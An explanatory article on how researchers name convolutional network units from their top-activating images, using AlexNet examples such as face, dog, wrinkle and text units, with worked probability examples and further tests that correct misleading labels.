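# Convolutional units that respond to wrinkles or printed text: how top-activating images mislead, and how tests correct the reading

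## How a unit is named from the images that excite it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "tiger shark" or "school bus". A convolutional neural network is a classifier made of layers, most of which apply small filters to the output of the layer before. Training sets the filters' values, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a particular filter responds to. They usually search a large collection of photographs for the few that excite the filter most, then name the filter after what those photographs show. The name can be wrong, and researchers can correct it with further tests in which they compute artificial images, edit real ones, or switch the filter off.

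Much of this work uses AlexNet, a network design that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and eight layers with learned weights, the first five of which are convolutional. Its 1,000 outputs correspond to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained a nearly identical network on the 2012 edition of ImageNet and released it with a tool for inspecting its filters one at a time.

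### What a convolutional layer computes

A picture enters the 2015 network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, 227 pixels on a side. A filter is a small block of weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the number lying under it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum then goes through a rectifier, which replaces any negative number with zero. In symbols, the output of filter k at row i and column j is

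a_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u, v) · x_c(s·i + u, s·j + v))

Here x_c is the c-th input grid, w_k holds the filter's weights, b_k is the constant and s is the step by which the filter moves. The sum runs over all input grids c and all positions (u, v) inside the filter.

A *unit* is one filter, applied with the same weights at every position; many papers call it a channel, a feature map or a neuron. The number it outputs at one position is an *activation*, and the grid of all its activations for one picture is its *activation map*. AlexNet's first layer has 96 units, whose filters cover 11×11 pixels and move four pixels at a time.

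From the second layer on, each layer takes the activation maps of the layer below as its input. Filters in the second layer combine responses to edges and patches of colour, and filters in the third combine the results. After some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. By the fifth convolutional layer, conv5, the 2015 network has 256 units, each with a 13×13 activation map, so one photograph yields 169 activations per unit. The maps keep the layout of the picture, so something in the upper left of the picture causes a high value in the upper left of a map.

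A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the picture that can affect a single activation. It grows with depth, because each filter covers several positions in the layer below, and each of those covers several positions further down. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared the theoretical size of this field with its measured size. They took the images that most excited a unit, made about 5,000 copies of each with an 11×11 patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet, the theoretical field was a square 131 pixels a side, and the measured one was about 60. For the pooling step just after the fifth convolutional layer, the theoretical field was 195 pixels a side and the measured one about 70.

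A square 70 pixels wide has about an eighth of the area of one 195 pixels wide, so most of a crop to the full theoretical field barely affects the activation. A person naming the unit from that crop cannot tell which part of it does.

### From 1.28 million photographs to nine

The top-image procedure starts with a trained network and a dataset, usually the training set. The researcher runs every image through the network and records the highest activation in each unit's map. For each unit, the researcher sorts the images by this score, keeps the top nine, and crops each to the receptive field of the position where the maximum occurred. A person then looks at the nine crops and says what they have in common.

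*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of the 2012 training set as 1,281,167 images. Naming a unit from nine of them uses about one image in 142,000. A full pass over the set produces some 217 million activations for one conv5 unit, and the name is based on nine of these. One such pass over all units takes 40 hours, according to the 2015 tool's documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' catalogue page, *DeepVis Toolbox*.

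The top-activating images also leave out images that excite the unit moderately or not at all, and both kinds are needed to decide what its name should cover and exclude. In the 2015 network, the top nine images of conv5 unit 151 all show human faces. When Yosinski and colleagues fed the network other pictures, the unit also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, so "human face" would have been too narrow a name. The top images can also miss a second kind of input entirely. Unit 2 of the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images contain no flowers, but it responded to flowers on a blanket in one of the test pictures.

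Even a long list of top images can make a unit look more selective than it is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran the ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the activations for the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. In the first fully connected layer, which follows conv5, they found a unit for which 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. But the set contained 1,241 Monarch photographs, whose activations were spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 of them produced an activation of exactly zero.

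The last step is naming the unit, and the name depends on who chooses it. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, calls subjective interpretation a major limitation of visualisation methods, because the inventors of a method typically judge its pictures themselves. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by paying outside workers. Each worker saw the top 60 images for a unit, with everything outside the active region masked, and described a common theme in their own words. The worker then marked the images that did not fit and said whether the theme was, for example, a colour, a texture, an object part or an object. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in three images that the unit responded to least. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above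 75%.

Precision in this sense measures how well a name fits the top images, so it cannot distinguish between two names that fit them equally well. If all 60 images show clothing and all the clothing is creased, "clothing" and "creases" both score 100%, and the worker will probably write down the more familiar word.

### Methods that need a dataset and methods that need only the network

Yosinski and colleagues divide methods for studying single units into two groups. Dataset-centric methods, such as the top-image procedure, need both a trained network and images to run through it. Network-centric methods need only the network. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit, which produces a synthetic image. A top image has to come from the dataset, so it includes whatever background and other objects were in the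 photograph. A synthetic image avoids this limit but has other faults.

Deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, is dataset-centric as well, although its output looks like a drawing. It starts from one activation that one real image has produced, and works back towards the pixels responsible:

1. Set every other activation in the layer to zero.
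2. Undo the pooling. On the way up, the network has recorded where each maximum came from, and the method puts the value back in that place.
3. Apply the rectifier, so that only positive values remain.
4. Apply the layer's own filters in reverse (flipped vertically and horizontally) to obtain a pattern in the layer below.
5. Repeat until the pattern reaches the pixels.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes this computation as the backward pass that computes gradients during training, except that it uses a different rule at the rectifier.

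The deconvolved picture shows which structures inside a crop contributed to the activation, which can overturn a first impression. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine crops that Zeiler and Fergus print seem to have little in common because their foreground objects differ, but the deconvolved versions all show the grass in the background. To check that such pictures identify the right region, they slid a grey square across test images. When the square covered the region that appeared in the deconvolved picture, activity in the corresponding unit's map fell sharply. They print only three examples, but the check is direct because it alters the input and measures the unit's response.

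Deconvolution still depends on which images are chosen. When applied to the top nine images for conv5 unit 2, it returns nine versions of dog faces and doesn't show that the unit also responds to flowers.

### Why a hidden unit need not match a class

The units of the convolutional layers are *hidden*, meaning that they lie between the input and the output. Training compares the network's final output with the image's label and adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error. Only the 1,000 outputs have classes assigned to them. A conv5 unit can come to respond to anything, provided that the response helps the later layers, so it need not correspond to a class such as dogs or buses. Conv5 also has only 256 units, too few for each class to have its own.

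The later layers often benefit from features that many classes share. ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs contain them, and unit 151 responds to them. Yosinski and colleagues also report units that respond to text, which is not one of the 1,000 classes either. They argue that faces and text provide partial information that is useful for deciding the class later.

Networks trained on scenes are stronger evidence of this, because their labels name no objects. Zhou and colleagues trained the AlexNet design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Paid workers identified more object units in this network than in the same design trained on ImageNet, whose labels do name objects. A second experiment suggests why. The researchers removed objects one at a time from a correctly classified picture for as long as the network still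 recognised the scene. In bedroom pictures, the bed was among what remained 87% of the time, so a unit that responds to beds would help the network recognise bedrooms. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar result for a larger network, VGG-16, trained on 365 scene categories. The units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, including airplanes, along with 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

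Researchers disagree about how well the word "detector" fits such units. Gale and colleagues argue that it overstates what the units do. In their view, the butterfly output responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things, which would explain why some butterflies are at the top of the list and others are at zero.

### What makes a unit respond, and what the network does with the response

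Calling a unit a "clothing detector" implies both that clothing in the picture raises the unit's activation and that the network uses this activation to recognise clothing. CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of notes on a 2016 Stanford lecture, mentions activations that follow wrinkled clothes, "not the clothing itself". If a unit does respond to wrinkles, later layers could still use its activation to recognise a T-shirt, because T-shirts tend to be wrinkled. The name would then be wrong about what activates the unit, though reasonably accurate about how the network uses it.

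The network's wiring makes it unlikely that later layers use a conv5 unit for only one purpose. After pooling, each unit outputs a 6×6 grid of values, which supplies 36 of the 9,216 inputs to the first fully connected layer. Each of that layer's 4,096 outputs has its own weights for those 36 values, so a response to wrinkles may count in favour of one class and against another.

The grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus shows that the part of an image a unit responds to can differ from the part the network relies on to classify it. For each position of the square, they recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture, and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on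 the wheel. Someone who looked only at that unit would have concluded that the network recognised the car by its lettering.

In another of their photographs, of several objects, the strongest unit responded to human faces, while the classifier's output depended on the dog. According to the CS231n notes, covering one of the people made the correct class more probable. The strongest response in the layer was therefore to faces the classifier did not need, one of which apparently interfered with the classification.

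These results come from single photographs, and the grey square cannot isolate one unit's contribution because it hides part of the picture from all 256 units at once. If the probability falls when the square covers the wheel, the result depended on the wheel, but any number of units may have carried that information. The car example shows only that the lettering mattered less to the result than the wheel did, so the text unit may still have contributed. To measure one unit's contribution, the researcher has to leave the picture unchanged and change the unit's output.

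## The wrinkle unit, and why its top images suggest clothing

The example of a unit that responds to wrinkles rather than the clothes they are on comes from a four-minute YouTube demonstration of a 2015 tool. The tool's documentation, *Deep Visualization Toolbox* (Yosinski), recommends the video as a quick tour of its features. *Lecture 9* (Li, Karpathy and Johnson, 2016), the slides for a Stanford lecture of 3 February 2016, links to the same video. The CS231n remark about units that respond to wrinkled clothes is an anonymous note-taker's record of what the class saw.

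This evidence is thin because the notes are one listener's summary and give no unit number, activations or description of the units' top images. In the written paper, Yosinski and colleagues list detectors they found with the tool for text, flowers, fruit, faces and shoulders, but not wrinkles. The example is therefore an anecdote that illustrates a kind of error, not a measurement. The researchers released the trained network with the tool, so anyone could search it for a unit that behaves this way, and a documented unit would be much better evidence than the notes.

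The wording also leaves open whether the units respond to creases on any surface, only to creases on clothes like those in the video, or to something that usually accompanies creases, such as narrow bands of soft shadow. A unit that responds to creases on any surface is a *wrinkle unit* in the strict sense, and this is the simplest case to analyse.

The tool suits this kind of discovery because it shows a unit's top images beside its live response. The window displays the camera picture and the selected unit's activation map, with the unit's top nine training images, their deconvolved versions and nine synthetic images at the side. Someone who concludes from the top nine images that the unit detects clothing can hold up a shirt, crease it or smooth it, and watch the map. Yosinski and colleagues found conv5 steady enough to observe live. The probabilities for the 1,000 classes often changed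 from camera noise alone, but conv5 units kept detecting faces, shoulders and text while people moved in front of the camera.

### What nine pictures of clothing can show

Wrinkles and clothing are *confounded features*, meaning that they usually occur together in photographs, so a response to one looks like a response to the other. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) give blue and sky as another example in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. A method for locating one concept in such a pair inside a network can also pick up the other and mislead people who rely on the result.

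Some invented numbers show how poorly nine pictures separate two confounded features. Suppose that 95% of the strongly wrinkled patches in a dataset lie on clothing, and the rest on curtains, bedding, paper bags and so on. A pure wrinkle unit responds to strong wrinkles wherever they occur. A pure clothing unit responds to clothing, creased or smooth, and to nothing else. Each top image of the wrinkle unit then has a 0.95 chance of showing clothing, and the chance that all nine do is

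0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

All nine top images would certainly show clothing if the unit responded to clothing, and would do so with probability 0.63 if it responded to wrinkles. This result is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with a clothing unit as with a wrinkle unit. A researcher who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 61% confident that the unit responds to clothing.

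The result depends heavily on how much the two features overlap. If only 80% of strongly wrinkled patches lie on clothing, the top nine images for a wrinkle unit all show clothing with probability 0.8^9, or about 0.13. Nine clothing images are then about 7.5 times as likely from a clothing unit as from a wrinkle unit, and the same researcher should be 88% confident that the unit detects clothing. The last column of the table gives the number of top images, all showing clothing, needed to raise that ratio to 20.

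| Share of strongly wrinkled patches that lie on clothing | Chance that a wrinkle unit's top nine all show clothing | Factor in favour of "clothing" | Clothing pictures needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.91 | 1.1 | 299 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 1.6 | 59 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 512 | 5 |

To know which row applies, a researcher would have to count the wrinkled patches in the dataset and note what each one is on, which ImageNet's class labels do not record. In practice, people judge the overlap between wrinkles and clothing by intuition, or do not consider it because they never think of wrinkles as something the unit might detect.

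The calculation also assumes that the nine images are independent and equally likely to show clothing. Top images probably don't meet these assumptions. Several may come from one class of knitwear or show the same person in the same coat. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a finding by Graziani and colleagues that the images with the highest activations either look alike or exaggerate the pattern in question. If the nine images amounted to only three independent ones, the chance that a wrinkle unit's top images all show clothing would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, in the 80% case, and the factor in favour of "clothing" would drop from 7.5 to about 2. The share of patches that show clothing may also be different among the most extreme ones. If the deepest creases in the dataset are nearly all on clothes, the right figure for the top nine is higher than 80% or 95%, and the nine images are even weaker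 evidence for "clothing".

The same nine photographs can be much better evidence if the researcher also checks them for wrinkles. Suppose all nine show strongly wrinkled clothing, but only 60% of the clothing patches in the dataset are strongly wrinkled. A pure clothing unit would produce nine such pictures with probability 0.6^9, or about 0.01, and the wrinkle unit would do so with probability 0.63, so the photographs favour "wrinkles" by a factor of more than 60. If 95% of the clothing patches were strongly wrinkled, both units would produce the nine pictures with probability 0.63, and the pictures would favour neither name. The pictures would also do little to separate the wrinkle unit from a unit that responds only to wrinkles on clothes. That unit produces nine pictures of wrinkled clothing every time, so they favour it by the same factor of 1.6.

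One curtain among the nine top images would be only weak evidence that the unit responds to wrinkles rather than clothing. It would rule out a pure clothing unit, but real units are seldom so pure. If 2% of a clothing unit's top images show something else by accident, it has a 15% chance of showing exactly one exception in nine, compared with 30% for a wrinkle unit whose top images are 95% clothing. The curtain would therefore favour "wrinkles" by a factor of two, and a person who had already settled on "clothing" could reasonably dismiss it as noise.

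### Human faces, cats and lions

A name can also describe part of what excites a unit but be too narrow. "Human face" was too narrow for conv5 unit 151, which Yosinski and colleagues describe as a detector of human and animal faces. They add that it keeps responding despite changes in scale, pose, lighting and context, as a user can see by moving in front of the camera.

A small difference in response strength can produce this error even without confounding. Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of human and animal faces, and that the unit's activations average 11 for human faces and 10 for animal faces. Suppose both sets of activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an image needs an activation above 14 to enter the top nine. About 1 in 740 human faces exceeds 14, compared with about 1 in 32,000 animal faces, so human faces outnumber animal faces by about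 43 to 1 above the threshold. There is then an 81% chance that all nine top images show people, even though the average animal face excites the unit 91% as strongly as the average human face.

The numbers are again invented, and real activations need not follow a bell curve. But in real units too, a slight preference can look absolute among the very highest activations. The top nine images show which kind of face produces the highest activations, but not how much higher its activations typically are. To decide whether "human" belongs in the name, a researcher has to compare typical activations for human faces with those for other faces.

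The evidence for the wider name is also modest. It consists of a cat picture, a photograph of lions and what the researchers saw when they used the tool. One clear counterexample is enough to refute "responds only to human faces", but this evidence does not establish where the response ends. For example, it does not show whether the unit responds to birds, fish, cartoon faces or an electrical socket with two holes above a slot. The wider label is still a guess, as the first one was, so it needs its own tests near the new boundary.

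### Dog faces and flowers

Unit 2 of conv5 presents a different problem. Its top images include dog faces and flowers on a blanket, and no label slightly broader than "dog face" also covers flowers. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* when it responds to two or more unrelated features.

A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* points out that a classifier trained on dogs should recognise both a close-up of a face and a wider view in profile, although the two look different. Such views are facets of one thing. Human faces and lion faces could also count as facets, since the word "face" covers both. Even dog faces and flowers, which people would judge unrelated, may have something in common that the network processes.

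A polysemantic unit does not necessarily harm a classifier. According to the superposition hypothesis, developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), a network can represent more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. Photographs contain far more useful features than conv5 has units. Suppose that one unit responds to dog faces and flowers, a second to fur and a third to petals. The next layer can then detect a dog when the first two units are active together, and a flower when the first and third are. Sharing a unit does little harm if the two features seldom appear at the same place in a picture. But a person who looks only at the first unit cannot tell from its activation which feature is present.

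Alternatively, unit 2 may respond to a single pattern that dog faces and flowers both contain. A dark, round spot surrounded by something lighter, for example, could be a nose, an eye or the centre of a flower. In that case the unit would not be polysemantic, and "dog face" would be wrong in the same way that "clothing" is wrong for a wrinkle unit, because it would describe the pattern's usual setting and not the pattern itself. This explanation is speculative, and one test picture cannot decide between it and superposition. The flowers in that picture were also part of a blanket, so the unit could have responded to some detail of the blanket's design. However, Yosinski and colleagues report that the synthetic images for this unit partly show flowers, which makes it less likely that the response to the blanket was a fluke.

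The top-image procedure would miss the flowers even in a much larger dataset. Suppose dog faces can drive a unit to an activation of 100, but flowers to 60 at most. Once nine dog faces score above 60, no flower can enter the top nine, however many flower photographs the dataset contains. A longer list would eventually include a curtain or a paper bag for the confounded pair, but for unit 2 it helps only if it reaches the lower activations where flowers start to appear.

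Naming a unit after what it responds to most is reasonable for a short label, but the name is a less reliable guide to what the unit contributes to the network. An activation of 60 at a given position adds 60% as much to the next layer's sums as an activation of 100 there, and moderate activations are usually far more common than extreme ones. If flowers are frequent in the dataset, much of what unit 2 passes on to later layers may come from flowers.

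### The same unit with a different dataset

The top nine images depend on the dataset as well as on the unit. If a researcher runs a different set of photographs through the same network, the top nine change, even though the unit still responds the same way to any given picture.

If the pure wrinkle unit were run on photographs of furnished rooms, and only 30% of the strongly wrinkled patches in them lay on clothing, the chance that all nine top images showed clothing would fall to 0.3^9, or about 2 in 100,000. The top nine would probably show mostly curtains, cushions and bedclothes, and the researcher might label the unit "soft furnishings". That label would be as wrong as "clothing", but the disagreement would be useful, because what shirts share with curtains is a much better guess at the feature than what shirts share with each other.

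Bolukbasi and colleagues documented this effect in the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single elements of the model's internal state. The top sentences from one collection of text often seemed to share one simple concept, while those from another collection suggested a different concept for the same element. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of English. They advise testing any proposed meaning on more than one dataset.

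The finding does not show how often image classifiers have the same problem. BERT differs from AlexNet in its design and input, and the part of the illusion that comes from BERT's geometry may have no counterpart in conv5. The part that comes from the collections should apply to conv5 too, because it results from picking extreme examples from a limited set. ImageNet also covers only a narrow slice of possible photographs. According to the CS231n notes, a large portion of the features in networks trained on it respond to dogs because the training data contain so many dogs.

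This abundance has two effects that are easy to confuse. Training on many dogs makes the network more likely to develop units that respond to them. Searching a set with many dogs also makes dogs likely to fill the top nine images for any unit that responds to fur, floppy shapes or dark round eyes. When a researcher searches the training set itself, as Yosinski and colleagues did, nine dogs could reflect either effect. Running the trained network on photographs with few dogs would help to separate the two. If the unit does not respond to any of them, that supports the name "dog", but if it responds strongly to teddy bears and rugs, the name needs revision.

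### Looking below the highest activations

Even with a single dataset, a researcher can learn more by looking at images from other parts of the activation range. O'Mahony and colleagues argue for this and demonstrate it on artificial images in which they control the confounding. They accept that the highest activations are a good approximation for many purposes, and that looking only at them keeps the work manageable. But they say activations at other levels contain information about which features the network associates with each other, and that top images can hide this information.

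The pictures come from DSprites, a set of 700,000 images of 64×64 pixels, each showing a white square, oval or heart on a black background. The researchers trained a small network with two convolutional layers to name the shape. They chose training images in which shape was linked to position to an adjustable degree, with squares tending to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. When this link was strong, the network could use position as a shortcut. It did well on the training images, but its accuracy was close to chance on test images where position was unrelated to shape.

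Their main illustration uses a weaker link, in which position agreed with shape for about 60% of the training images. The network still did well on the unbiased test, so its accuracy did not reveal whether it had also learned about position. To find out, they compared its internal representations of 1,000 test images. Images of the same shape mostly had similar representations, but sorting the images by position also revealed faint bands of similarity. These bands were absent in a network trained without the link.

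They then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, and their positions followed no pattern. From these six alone, a reader would correctly conclude that the score depends on squareness, and perhaps that large squares score higher, but would have no reason to suspect that position matters. Next the researchers drew six images at random from the part of the ranking where the score crosses zero. Three were non-squares on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Near zero, being on the left seems to raise the score of non-squares, and being elsewhere seems to lower the score of squares.

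Simple arithmetic suggests how the top images can hide such an influence. Suppose shape and size add between −10 and +10 to the score, and a position on the left adds 1. A large, clear square gets close to 10 from shape and size alone, so the extra point has little effect on which squares score highest. When shape and size contribute close to 0, the same point can decide whether the score is positive.

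Six images are a small sample. If a third of all the images lie on the left, at least four of six would do so by chance about one time in ten. But O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at other strengths of the link. They also applied the idea to photographs from CelebA and Waterbirds, two standard datasets with known confounded features. They selected images with middling scores for a class, grouped them by their internal representations, and retrained the network on the ones that broke the usual association. They report better accuracy on the groups of images where the original network had done worst.

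All of this concerns output scores, one per class, so the method must be adapted for a conv5 unit. Class scores have a natural midpoint at zero, where the sign changes, but a convolutional unit's activations do not, because the rectifier turns every negative value into zero. The researcher can instead divide the positive activations into bands, from weakest to strongest, and draw the same number of images at random from each band. A plain random sample of the dataset would be inadequate because it might consist largely of images that barely activate the unit. A separate sample of images with zero activation is also useful for seeing which images do not activate the unit.

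For the wrinkle unit, such a sample would help at both high and low activations. Suppose the researcher draws 100 images from the bands for strong wrinkles, and 5% of strongly wrinkled patches lie on something other than clothing. The sample would contain five exceptions on average, and the chance of finding none would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, compared with 63% for the top nine images alone. The sample of images with zero activation would include smooth shirts and well-pressed suits, which should activate a clothing unit. The smooth shirts may well be the more persuasive evidence, because a person who sees a shirt with an activation of zero will immediately ask how it differs from the shirts at the top.

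Top images can mislead in opposite ways. The wrinkle unit's top images show clothing, which has no influence of its own on the activation, while the top images for the DSprites "square" score hide the influence of position. Sampling images from the full range of activations can reveal both errors, provided that the features don't always occur together in the dataset. If every wrinkle were on clothing and every piece of clothing were wrinkled, samples from all levels would fit "wrinkles" and "clothing" equally well, and the researcher would have to create pictures of one without the other.

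### Why a classifier might learn wrinkles

Training does not favor detecting garments over detecting creases, as long as responding to creases helps the later layers. O'Mahony and colleagues note that networks have learned to use backgrounds and the locations of accompanying objects, and that they may rely on such patterns when these are easier to learn than the features that define the class.

Several ImageNet classes are garments, and others, such as quilts, shower curtains and plastic bags, also fold and crumple. Detecting creases helps a network distinguish all of these from rigid objects such as cars and cups. Creases are also small enough to fit in the small measured receptive field of a unit in the middle of the network, while the outline of a whole coat is often too large.

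For several years, many researchers would have explained a wrinkle unit by the general claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on surface texture more than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues argued this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They tested people and networks on pictures in which the two conflict, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by the shape, whereas the networks more often went by the texture. The researchers then trained a network on ImageNet photographs with repainted surfaces, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and it relied much more on shape. The preference therefore came at least partly from the training images, not from the network's design alone.

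In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert and colleagues disputed the general claim. They objected that making a network choose between conflicting cues in a picture does not measure how much it depends on either cue. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how far performance fell. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (the form of small parts), and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. They also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

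The two experiments measure different things, so both sets of results can be correct. A network may classify an image by its elephant skin when the cues conflict, and still lose more accuracy when the shapes in an ordinary photograph are scrambled. The later paper weakens the inference from the first result to the general claim that these networks rely on texture rather than shape, and texture bias is no longer a safe explanation for what any particular unit does.

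A wrinkle unit would fit either account, because fine creases across cloth are a texture, while a single deep fold, with a lit side and a shaded side, is a small shape. Both experiments measured the final answers of whole networks, so neither shows what one conv5 unit responds to. A unit could respond to texture in a network that classifies mainly by local shape, or to shirts themselves in a network with a strong texture bias.

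## Units that respond to printed text in networks with no text class

Researchers have reported text units in several image classifiers that have no class for text. These units should be easier to name than wrinkle units, because print appears on objects that have little else in common, such as book covers, buses, bottles and shop fronts. If a unit's nine top images show a mixture like this, a person will probably notice the lettering. The name "text" is still a guess, because writing has thin strokes, sharp contrasts and evenly spaced rows, and any of these could activate a unit without the others.

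Yosinski and colleagues found text detectors in conv4 and conv5 of their 2015 network. They used live activation maps and synthetic images, and recommend using the two together. They do not identify any text unit by number, print its top images or describe the writing they showed it. The finding is better documented than the wrinkle example because the researchers report it themselves, but readers cannot check a particular unit from their description.

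### Why a classifier learns to detect text

Text can provide the useful partial information that Yosinski and colleagues describe because it appears in some ImageNet classes far more often than in others. Web sites, comic books, crossword puzzles, street signs, book jackets and menus consist largely of print. School buses, ambulances, pill bottles and packets usually carry some, while sharks and spaniels almost never do. If lettering appeared in 90% of menu photographs and 3% of dog photographs (invented figures), detecting it would multiply the odds of "menu" over "dog" by 30.

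Later layers can also use the position of the print. Print that fills the whole picture fits a web site or a menu, while a strip of print along the side of a large object fits a bus.

ImageNet has no class labelled "text", but it does have classes for crossword puzzles and menus, which a network cannot easily learn to recognise without learning something about print. The phrase "no text class" is therefore a little misleading. Units that respond to faces are more surprising, because ImageNet has no class that consists mainly of faces.

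An object's frequency alone is probably not enough to produce a unit that detects it. In Zhou and colleagues' scene-trained network, the correlation between how often an object appeared in the database and how often the units detected it was 0.54, so frequency accounts for about 29% of the variation. Print is common in photographs, but by Yosinski and colleagues' explanation it also has to help separate the classes.

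*B-cos Networks* (2022), which proposes a network design intended to be easier to interpret, describes a "watermark neuron", number 341. The researchers inspected the 500 images that activated it most and consistently found text, either in the scene or laid over the photograph. A large share of these images came from a few classes, and the researchers concluded that watermarks are highly informative about the class.

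The paper also points out that only a fraction of the classes appear among the 500 images. But any 500 images can cover at most half of 1,000 classes, and a random draw from equally large classes would cover about 390. The uneven shares are better evidence, though they could also arise if the unit responded most strongly to one style of lettering that is common in a few classes.

### Text units in other networks

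Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, found a unit that responds to printed text in R-CNN, a system that locates objects in photographs. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph, stretches or squeezes each one to 227×227 pixels, and passes it through an AlexNet-type network. The researchers trained this network on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection whose 20 object classes include buses, bottles and television sets, but not text.

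To see what a unit responds to, Girshick et al. (2014) ran about 10 million regions from the PASCAL test photographs through their network. They sorted the regions by the unit's activation, discarded those that overlapped a higher-scoring one, and printed the top 16. They show six of the 256 units from the pooling step after conv5, and one of them responds to text. The figure's caption calls text a "concept", while the main text calls it one of the "more abstract patterns", which suggests that they were not sure how to classify it.

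This result adds to the 2015 report because Girshick and colleagues searched photographs they had not used for training, so the text theme does not depend on picking extreme examples from the training set. However, the two collections are fairly similar, since all the PASCAL photographs and about half of the ImageNet ones came from Flickr. Girshick and colleagues also chose the six units by hand as a representative sample, so the figure does not show how many of the 256 units respond to text.

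The appendix to *Feature Visualization* contains another example, from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a deeper network with a different design. A unit in layer 4a, in the middle of the network, is captioned "Text, rivets". The appendix shows synthetic images for the unit but reports no test of whether it responds to text or rivets.

*Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification* (2017) examined a network trained on scanned documents by looking at the nine image patches that most activated each unit, along with their deconvolved versions. Units in conv5 tended to respond to particular arrangements of text, and by that layer the network distinguished handwriting from typeset text. According to the paper, nobody had given the network explicit information about the type of text. But "handwritten" is one of the collection's 16 document classes, so the labels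 did supply some of that information.

Text units appeared in the 2015 network, R-CNN and InceptionV1, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one design. But all three networks learned from ImageNet, and a network trained on very different photographs might not develop text units. The document network provides little evidence on this question because it was trained almost entirely on images of text.

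### When a text unit looks like an object detector

Print appears on many kinds of object, but a text unit's top images may show only a few of them. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class on average, so menus alone could fill the top nine. If a unit responds most to small, closely set print, all nine images may show menus or web sites, and a person could reasonably call it a menu detector or a screen detector. The top 500 images of the "watermark neuron" are concentrated in a few classes, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

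Cropping the images to the theoretical receptive field makes the error more likely. The crop may show most of a bus, including its windows, wheels and the lettering on its side, while the much smaller measured field covers only the lettering. Someone who saw only a wide crop of the car that Zeiler and Fergus tested might well have named the text unit after the car.

If the unit responds to text, its activation should stay high for a page torn from a book and fall for a bottle without a label. A bottle detector should do the opposite. A few such photographs, or pictures with the print painted out, would be enough to show whether the unit detects text or bottles.

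People can also make the reverse mistake and name a unit after text when it responds to something else. Literate adults read print without trying to, so they may notice the writing in a picture first. If a unit responds to rows of bus windows, its top images will also contain a lot of lettering, and a hurried observer could name the unit after that. Girshick and colleagues mention a unit for "triangular structures with windows", so units roughly like this do occur.

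### Three readings of "text"

Even if a unit responds to the print and not to the object underneath, the word "text" covers several possible features. The unit may respond to letter shapes, to any dense group of thin, high-contrast strokes, or to small marks spaced regularly along a line. Ordinary English print has all three properties, so top images that show only English print cannot show which of them the unit responds to. The table gives the response each reading predicts for less ordinary pictures.

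| Picture | Letter shapes | Dense strokes | Regular rows of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters in random order | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A script absent from the training images | Weak, unless its characters resemble familiar letters | Strong if the characters are dense | Strong |
| Letters cut into pieces and scattered | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| One letter on its own | Strong | Weak | Weak |
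| A row of rivets | Weak | Weak | Strong |

In the first row, it matters how the text is scrambled. Reordering the letters keeps every letter, stroke and interval, so it only tests whether the unit responds to whole words. Cutting the letters up tests whether the response depends on their shapes. A real unit may also combine these features, for example by responding to rows of marks in general but more strongly to rows of letters.

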